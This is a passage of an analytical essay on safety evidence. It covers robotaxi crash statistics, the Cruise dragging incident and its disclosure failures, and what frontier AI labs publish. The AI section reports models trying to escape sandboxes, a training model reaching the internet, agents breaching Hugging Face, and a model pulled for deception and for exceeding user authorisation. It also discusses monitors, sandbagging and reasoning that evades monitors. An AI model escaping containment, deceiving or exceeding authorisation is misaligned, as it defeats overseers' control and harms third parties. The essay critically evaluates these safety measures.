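Some critics cited by Infobae object that the human drivers in the comparison include distracted people and people in old cars, so it mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That would reduce total crashes by roughly one eighth. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent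 models. This is a good reply to the objection about old cars, although Waymo helped produce the evidence.

### What outsiders have checked

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach to unreported crashes by reading the descriptions that companies had sent to NHTSA and asking whether a reasonable person would have told the police, disregarding the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. They judged that only 159 of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies might have met that standard.

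Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars rarely hit the car in front. They were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, but that difference could be due to chance. The study included only 3 crashes with cyclists, too few for a useful comparison. That rate was slightly above the human rate, with an interval from about a third of the human rate to almost four times it.

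Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from Waymo giving more weight to the busy streets where its taxis drive. The periods and areas also differ. Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate in both comparisons, by 90% in its own and 76% in theirs, so the general finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes is more credible than the exact percentage.

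Teoh and colleagues still needed Waymo's mileage figures, because the US has no national requirement to report them. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, since other operators publish little or no mileage. Companies had also redacted nearly all the crash descriptions at least partly, and some completely. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS accepted that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", while the institute called for better federal monitoring.

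The study also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Empty cars lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving, because they have no occupants to injure. Waymo points out that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, so I expect empty cars to explain only a small part of the result.

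Journals have peer-reviewed the papers behind Waymo's method, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo also lets researchers download the crash list, mileage and benchmark data, and its release notes link to older versions, so readers can see when a definition has changed (Waymo, 2025). Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance, in which staff advise a car that is unsure what to do, in line with industry best practice. That audit concerns only remote assistance and doesn't verify the crash rates or the conclusion of the safety case.

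### Which claim do the crash rates support?

The crash rates support the claim that Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human-driven fleet on surface streets in these areas. They leave several other claims open:

- **Freeways.** The comparison excludes them. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how it handles construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a newspaper report.
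- **The current software.** Waymo pools every release since the service began, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse. A recent update could make the cars worse without changing the total much.
- **Careful drivers.** The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues note that beating it doesn't make a vehicle "safe".
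- **Dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody.** In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, the kind of incident that an injury rate misses.

Phil Koopman, whose work on indicators the previous section described, has argued that companies can use aggregate dashboards as public relations and to play down such cases, according to Infobae. But Waymo says in its FAQ that it uses the hub's crash data to check its process after releasing a new version, not to prove that the cars are safe enough. It makes that claim before the release, in its safety case.

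Waymo has described how it builds its safety case but has not published the case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) gives the case's top-level goal as "absence of unreasonable risk" and describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper". It explains how Waymo sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving, or the running of the service, and then sets acceptance criteria for each.

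*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve such criteria. In one, Waymo predicts the new version's collision rate from simulations and past driving and compares it with a human benchmark. In another, it tests whether the car avoids collisions as well as a model of a sober, attentive driver, which is a stricter standard than the average human driver. A third covers stops and breakdowns that block traffic. These criteria address several gaps in the crash data, but the paper gives no targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on which metrics to use.

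An outsider can therefore trace the claim that Waymo has fewer crashes than people back to the crash figures, but can't trace the claim that the cars are safe enough. Waymo could narrow this gap by publishing the predicted collision rate for each major release in advance. Readers could then compare it with the actual rate to see whether Waymo's testing reliably predicts how the cars perform on the road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already describes monitoring whether the cars meet the metrics on which the company based approval.

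### Aurora's safety case and its readiness percentage

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published the claims in its safety case. Its Safety Case Framework breaks down the top-level claim, that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, under five principles. The vehicle must be proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company must be trustworthy. Each principle is divided into more detailed claims, and each of these has an owner at Aurora who must make sure the evidence is complete.

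Outsiders can look for missing claims in this structure, which they can't do with a crash rate. But they can't see whether the evidence is good, and some claims are vague. Beuse and Lieu quote one that requires Aurora to review "prevailing industry best practices and standards" and document its adherence. They deliberately left the standards unnamed so that Aurora could drop outdated ones without rewriting the argument. This is convenient for engineers, but it makes it hard for readers to think of a result that would prove the claim false.

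Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. Before that, it regularly gave investors a percentage called the Autonomy Readiness Measure, a weighted measure of how complete the claims were in the safety case for that route. A reading of 95% did not mean that the truck was 95% safe, handled 95% of situations, or had a 95% chance of being ready on time. The measure passed 90% during 2024, yet that October Aurora postponed the launch from the end of the year to the following April.

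The weights matter because the missing 1% of a safety case that is 99% complete might be an unsigned form or evidence that the truck can stop safely after a tyre bursts. An outsider who had the framework but not the weights, the status of each claim or the evidence could not recalculate the percentage or tell what was missing. The percentage was a reasonable enough measure of progress for investors, and more informative than a promised launch date. As a safety metric, however, it had no threshold except 100%, and Aurora itself decided when each claim was complete.

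An outside engineering firm has reviewed Aurora's safety case, not just the percentage. Beuse and Lieu want every developer to share its safety case openly, but oppose a legal requirement because they fear it would turn the work into box-ticking.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla has published its Vehicle Safety Report since 2018. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in use, and gave the US average as one per 702,000 miles. A human driver has to supervise Autopilot, so its crash rate reflects the driver and the system together, whereas Waymo's figures are for cars with nobody at the wheel.

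Miles per crash is also a confusing unit. Waymo's FAQ gives an example from a checklist for studies of this kind. One system goes from 750,000 miles per crash to 1 million, and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the crash rate falls by 25% for the first and 50% for the second. Tesla's figures convert to 0.16 and 1.42 crashes per million miles, which suggests a reduction of 89%.

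Critics have three main objections to reading this as the effect of Autopilot:

- **Road type.** Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The US average covers all roads.
- **Vehicle age.** The average American car is more than 12 years old. Most Teslas are much newer and have better brakes, crash protection and warning systems.
- **Crash definition.** Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. The national average came from police reports, which include many milder crashes.

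Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, tested how much such differences matter by comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas that people drove themselves using only the active safety features. In earlier Tesla data, Autopilot appeared to have a 43% lower crash rate. After he adjusted for road type, its crash rate was only 10% lower, and after he also adjusted for drivers' ages, it was 11% higher. These results show that the original comparison couldn't establish that Autopilot made driving safer. They aren't good evidence that Autopilot is dangerous, because the data were sparse and his adjustments rough.

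Tesla addressed some of the criticism in November 2025, when it published new figures for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It claimed about 5 million miles per major collision, compared with a US average of about 700,000. It counted a collision as major if an airbag or other restraint deployed, and it separated highways from other roads. It also added figures for Teslas that people drove manually, which allow a comparison that largely controls for vehicle age.

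Even the better comparison is limited because drivers choose when to switch the system on, and probably switch it off when the road looks difficult. When a driver takes over and prevents a crash, no crash is counted against the system. Tesla also doesn't publish crash and mileage data that would let others repeat the calculation, as Waymo does. Readers can conclude at most that drivers who use the system have few serious crashes where they choose to use it.

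### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, applied the bound from the previous section to road deaths. Americans die at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, with no deaths at all, the fleet would need to drive

3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

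A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 274 million miles. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) cite the work behind these estimates in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report by the British research firm TRL, when they call it largely unfeasible to prove safety through test mileage before deployment.

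At the end of June 2026, Waymo was 3.7 million miles short of RAND's 275 million. It had earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so it would have passed that distance in early July. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and Waymos have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles, including an empty, stationary Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car hit and killed the rider. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly. But Waymo's comparison and the human statistics both include crashes regardless of fault, so anyone using this method has to count these two.

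The required mileage changes with the number of deaths or fatal crashes and with the human rate chosen as a benchmark.

| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with 0 | With 1 | With 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, all roads (RAND) | 1.09 | 275 million | 435 million | 578 million |
| British deaths, 2019 (Perren and colleagues) | 0.49 | 615 million | 974 million | 1.3 billion |
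| Vehicles in fatal crashes, Waymo's cities, no freeways (Teoh and colleagues) | 2.2 | 136 million | 215 million | 286 million |

The last row is the closest match to Waymo's driving. By that benchmark, Waymo had driven slightly too few miles in June, given its two fatal crashes. If it has had no others since, it reached the required 286 million miles in late July. It is still far short of the mileage required under RAND's national rate. I wouldn't put much weight on meeting any one benchmark, since an analyst who already knows the data could choose the one that gives the preferred answer. The formula also assumes the car stayed the same throughout, but Waymo has replaced its software many times.

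Waymo doesn't claim a result for deaths alone. It says in its FAQ that it has too few miles for statistical significance, so it combines deaths with serious injuries. Its figure of "95% fewer serious injury or worse crashes" therefore doesn't mean 95% fewer deaths.

### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, claimed in April 2023 that its cars had 54% fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in similar conditions.

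On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, but hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

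By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged her. But the company told journalists only about the human driver and the first impact. That day it also met with several government bodies, including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued its driverless permits. Cruise staff planned to show the full video without explaining it. Connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop, while Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

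The DMV learned of it from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the vehicles were unsafe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive resigned.

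General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In a report that Cruise published in January 2024, the firm said it had found no evidence that staff set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and a failure to understand the company's obligations to regulators and the public. The firm worked for the companies it was investigating, so I would treat its conclusion about intent with some caution, though its account of who knew what is still damaging to them.

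Cruise's penalties were small for a company its size. It agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Losing its permits hurt the company far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

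A crash rate counts one collision whether the car then stays put or drags someone along the road, so it would have missed what mattered most here. A safety case should include a claim that the car does not add to the harm after a collision, and that claim would have to be tested directly. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they lacked mileage data. They found that 35% of its reported crashes might have been serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but the two companies drove in different places and at different times.

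### Who should see what?

Cruise could decide what each agency heard because the agencies depended on it for information. Perren and colleagues designed a scheme for Britain's Department for Transport that would leave manufacturers less discretion. Manufacturers and operators would still supply most of the data, but the regulator would compare each company's results with human driving and with that company's past results. The regulator could then demand changes or propose an update to the vehicle's approval.

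| Who | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Reported indicators, the data behind investigated events, and the comparisons it makes itself |
| Manufacturer | The comparisons for its own vehicles, and any action it has to take |
| Public | Statistics for all the vehicles in the scheme together |

The regulator would also use police reports, public complaints and investigations, since a vehicle may not detect every event that matters. Cruise's car, for example, did not recognise what it had hit. Perren and colleagues recommend tracking near misses and broken traffic rules alongside crashes, each against a suitable measure of exposure. A small fleet might drive few miles but pass thousands of traffic lights, so red lights ignored per junction would give a usable figure much sooner than crashes per mile.

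They concede that nobody knows yet how well such leading indicators predict harm to people, and that finding out will require data from vehicles in use. There is also very little comparable data on human near misses. Someone would have to collect it, perhaps by putting cameras and sensors in ordinary cars.

How safe automated vehicles must be is a political choice. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, asked the public whether the vehicles should match a competent and careful driver, match a driver who never causes a crash, or beat the average human. Waymo's crash comparison is mainly relevant to the last standard. The Commissions also wanted the remaining risk shared fairly so that, for instance, a vehicle that is safer overall isn't more dangerous to pedestrians. A regulator would need separate figures for each group of road users to check this.

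The scheme proposed by Perren and colleagues does much more to inform regulators than to inform the public. Waymo already publishes more about itself than the regulator would release about any single company under the scheme. Suppose two firms drive the same number of miles, one with half the human crash rate and the other with 1.4 times the human rate. The public statistics would show automated vehicles crashing 5% less often than people, and passengers couldn't tell from them which firm's cars to avoid.

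## What do frontier AI developers publish, and which safety claims does it support?

Frontier AI developers have few records of harm comparable to self-driving companies' crash counts, because nobody routinely reports harms such as a chatbot helping someone plan a crime. Most of the numbers AI developers publish come from tests before release. Since the summer of 2026, they have also published figures on incidents in which their models broke out of the environments meant to contain them.

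### Four kinds of claim

A developer can give four main reasons for thinking a model is safe enough: the model cannot do serious harm, its safeguards block people who try to misuse it, it is unlikely to act against its instructions, and the developer will catch it if it does. Each reason needs its own evidence, and a good result for one is weak evidence for the others.

Capability tests provide evidence for or against the claim that a model cannot do a particular harm. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI ran the test with its production safeguards switched off, which is right for this claim because it concerns what the model could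 do for someone who got past them. Astra's score rules out any claim that it can't write such attacks. A low score would have been weaker evidence that it can't, since the testers might have prompted the model badly or given it poor tools.

Once a model can do the harm, its developer has to rely on the other reasons for thinking it safe. Safeguard tests measure how well the developer blocks misuse. In January 2026 Anthropic reported results for a new version of its classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked across many different requests. If the attempts were independent, the formula from the invented chatbot example would give an upper bound of about 2.4 successes per 100,000 attempts. Because real attackers adapt, the number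 of hours spent testing is more informative than this bound.

Behaviour tests measure how often a model acts against its instructions when nobody is trying to misuse it. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If every run carried an independent 1.5% risk, there would be a 95% chance of at least one attempt in 200 runs, so a company running thousands of agents would have to expect some attempts.

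The percentage is hard to apply to ordinary use, though. Testers often design such runs to provoke bad behaviour, which raises the rate, while a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which lowers it. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned, argues that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release.

Monitoring figures are evidence about whether someone will catch a bad action in time. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also tested the new monitoring system on records of a July incident in which its agents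 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that test, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

Both figures measure speed in cases that OpenAI already knew about. The claim depends at least as much on recall, the share of bad actions that the system flags. A monitor could catch one breach in 15 minutes and miss ten others. The replay was also a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to that incident.

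The meaning of a response-time target also depends on when timing starts. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A system that took a day to notice a problem and then alerted staff immediately would meet that target.

### Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model. Version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in February 2026 and changed some earlier commitments. Since then, Anthropic has also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

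A system card covers one model, while a risk report has to explain how the capabilities of all the company's models, the ways they could cause harm, and the safeguards fit together. If a test found that a classifier blocked nearly every attempt, for example, readers could use the risk report to see how much of Anthropic's argument depends on that classifier. The risk report is therefore more useful for tracing a number to a claim, but Anthropic can release more than one model between reports.

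Developers tend to state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, Anthropic described the risk as "very low but not negligible". Readers can follow the reasoning and disagree with it, but they can't easily tell what evidence would have changed "very low" to "low". Anthropic has also released figures on how much AI speeds up its own research, which help readers judge how quickly these conclusions might go out of date.

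In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a threshold called CB-1 but not the next one, CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns helping better-resourced teams with new kinds of weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

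No test measures "significant help" directly, because nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon with and without a chatbot. Developers use substitutes. They might ask experts to rate the model's plans, or compare how well people do at harmless laboratory tasks with and without its help. Someone at the company then decides whether the results amount to significant help. An outsider can read the scores and the definition of the threshold but can't verify the decision from them, because no score is equivalent to CB-2.

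If Anthropic was wrong that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, it applied unnecessary safeguards, but if it was wrong that the model had not reached CB-2, it released the model without protections it needed. Evidence that the model had not reached CB-2 therefore matters most to the public, but it is also harder to provide.

### OpenAI

OpenAI publishes its system cards on its Deployment Safety Hub website. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has material on all four kinds of claim. Its robustness chapter reports tests of jailbreaks and of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), and its alignment chapter reports tests of deception and of whether the model obeys restrictions. Nearly 30 pages deal with monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. The results on dangerous capabilities follow,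 under the heading of preparedness.

OpenAI's safety framework, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards even during its development.

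OpenAI staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed one of these levels and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI promises to publish its preparedness findings with each frontier release, but it does not promise to publish the two reports themselves.

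The 2025 framework sets no High or Critical level for several kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI put sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and undermining safeguards in a research category because it was still working out how to evaluate them. Behaviour tests can still decide whether a model is released. According to press reports recounted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it showed more deception than GPT-6 Astra and exceeded what users had authorised. Outsiders can infer that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's level of deception acceptable and GPT-6.1 Astra's too high, but they don't know where between the two the limit lies.

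OpenAI has made it easier to match tests to thresholds. The contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, groups evaluations by the level they help assess, such as High or Critical biological capabilities, and puts the rest under "additional informational assessments". Readers can see which results could have changed the classification and which are only background. The same distinction separates safety performance indicators from ordinary metrics. However, the headings alone don't show what score would have changed the classification.

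OpenAI also revises its cards after release. On 22 September, it noted in the Astra card's change log that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026). The note helps readers avoid comparing scores from different versions of a test. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists further additions, including an October addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra.

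In November 2026 OpenAI also released a running measure of its models' progress, called perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a text has *N* pieces and the model gave each actual piece a probability *pᵢ*, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, together with other evaluations, to set shared limits on capability. Before its model crossed a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, OpenAI proposes criteria that focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

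OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories would find perplexity values hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The published values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Because perplexity measures general ability, a model could cross a limit without becoming any more capable of causing the particular harm that worries people, or become much more capable of causing it without crossing a limit.

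### How GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI's cybersecurity finding for Astra is unusually well documented. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Before any release, OpenAI applied its strictest security controls to Astra, extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools, and kept many training and testing jobs paused until it had upgraded the systems they ran on, as Help Net Security reported.

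On 3 September OpenAI confirmed the classification and began the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

Expert-led tests are better evidence than ExploitBench that Astra meets the Critical level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in these tests, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the kernel (the core) of an operating system, and built working exploits. Its perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't establish that it meets the Critical level, because the benchmark uses known vulnerabilities and the level is about unknown ones. A perfect score also can't show how far the model's ability exceeds the test.

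A single success shows that a model can find and exploit such flaws. But to check the word "many" in OpenAI's description, a reader would want to know how many systems the experts tried, how often Astra succeeded, and how much help it had.

OpenAI decided to release Astra with restrictions. The general version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that only a group of testers would get the advanced capabilities at first. Under the framework, these restrictions are enough if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Readers can't check whether they do, because the phrase has no number attached and OpenAI employees decide what it means.

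InfoQ also notes that the Astra card reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra thus became more capable of harm while one way of detecting harmful behavior became less reliable. A safety case would have to address both changes, but the cybersecurity classification covers only the first.

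### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind publishes model cards for its Gemini models and, for some major releases, a separate report of results under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google also sets lower alert thresholds in its tests to get some warning before a model reaches a critical level.

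The February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer Google's newest model, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. A model reaches the critical level if it gives attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm, which Google has to infer from the model's performance on test problems. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the same alert threshold, so readers could learn little from the second alert about how much closer Gemini 3.1 Pro had come to the critical level.

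An alert threshold resembles a safety performance indicator because crossing it should lead to action. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Google's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Outsiders learn that the model reached the alert threshold and that Google found it had not reached the critical level. To judge that finding, they would also need the response plan and Google's reasons for the distance between the two thresholds.

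### OpenAI's safety cases for training

All three companies' cards describe finished models, but the incidents of 2026 showed that a model can do damage during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star".

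The guidelines have three parts, on technical safeguards, operations, and the investigation of incidents.

| Subject | What the documentation should cover |
|---|---|
| Training | Checks on training data, penalties for models that cheat, and a rule that automated graders must not see the model's reasoning |
| Measuring alignment | Behaviour tests, worst-case stress tests, and how often the model recognises a test, with thresholds that block further progress |
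| Containment | Sandboxes and networks that the developer has attacked with its own models to find gaps |
| Monitoring | Live detection with high recall, urgent alerts to a person on call, and records that nobody can alter |
| Operations | Written dissent about how the run could go wrong, approvals, audits, the ability to pause or undo a run, and the remaining risk |
| Incidents | Root causes, how staff detected the problem, and public disclosure afterwards |

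The rule about graders protects a model's reasoning as a source of evidence. If a grader could see the reasoning and punish plans to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning the plan in its reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the aim is to stop models from evading people who monitor their reasoning.

Several senior managers would review each case, and each could veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, lists the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist among them. The managers who run the training would be accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. The developer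 would also have to be able to identify everything a misaligned model had been used for, such as generating data or grading other models, so that it could remove the effects.

These requirements are demanding, and the vetoes and automatic pause give the documentation some power. But all the listed reviewers work for the developer, and approving a case is different from trying to find its flaws, which is the red team's job in the process that Buhl and colleagues designed.

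To be an argument, a list of topics also needs a top-level claim, for example that the chance of a model reaching outside systems stays below a stated level. A developer could complete every row of the table without saying how much risk is acceptable.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current position, but doubts that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it, which would make the incident count a better leading indicator. If a developer counts only successful escapes, strong sandboxes can hide a model's bad behavior.

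The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, addresses that gap. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it is less sure of the model's alignment. As employees and then customers get access, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

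Different evidence matters at different stages. A mediocre result on a behaviour test may be tolerable for a model with no internet connection but not for one that can read a company's internal messages. Under the new rules, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

OpenAI has disclosed some of its own failures. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in the September incident, the model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure supports only a claim about how fast OpenAI can stop a job once someone has decided to. Noticing the problem and making that decision is likely to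 take much longer.

The November post is less definite about review than the September guidelines. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. The word "may" leaves open which decisions the group has to see.

OpenAI says it has introduced a safety case process, but it does not appear to have published a safety case. The items on its safety page from early October to early November include system card addenda, policy updates and reports on misuse, but no safety case for a training run. The public therefore knows which subjects a case should cover, but has no example of the claims OpenAI made, the evidence it accepted, or an objection that led it to change its plans.

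The closest thing to a published set of safety claims comes from an outside assessment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four claims that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will examine at OpenAI: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim can turn out to be false, unlike a general statement that OpenAI takes alignment seriously. OpenAI says the outside assessments will complement its safety cases.

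### How developers compare

Few studies use the same method to compare what different developers publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from AI and from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning, and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

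The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among its competitors on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore score three times the median without inventing anything. The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes thresholds. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This helps explain why the trails for Opus 5.5 and Astra end in judgements, since a card can't show whether a number met a threshold that the company's policy never defined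 precisely.

Some companies also measure risk against what their competitors do. For instance, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promises to announce the change and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. The SaferAI researchers warn that provisions like this could lower standards across the industry.

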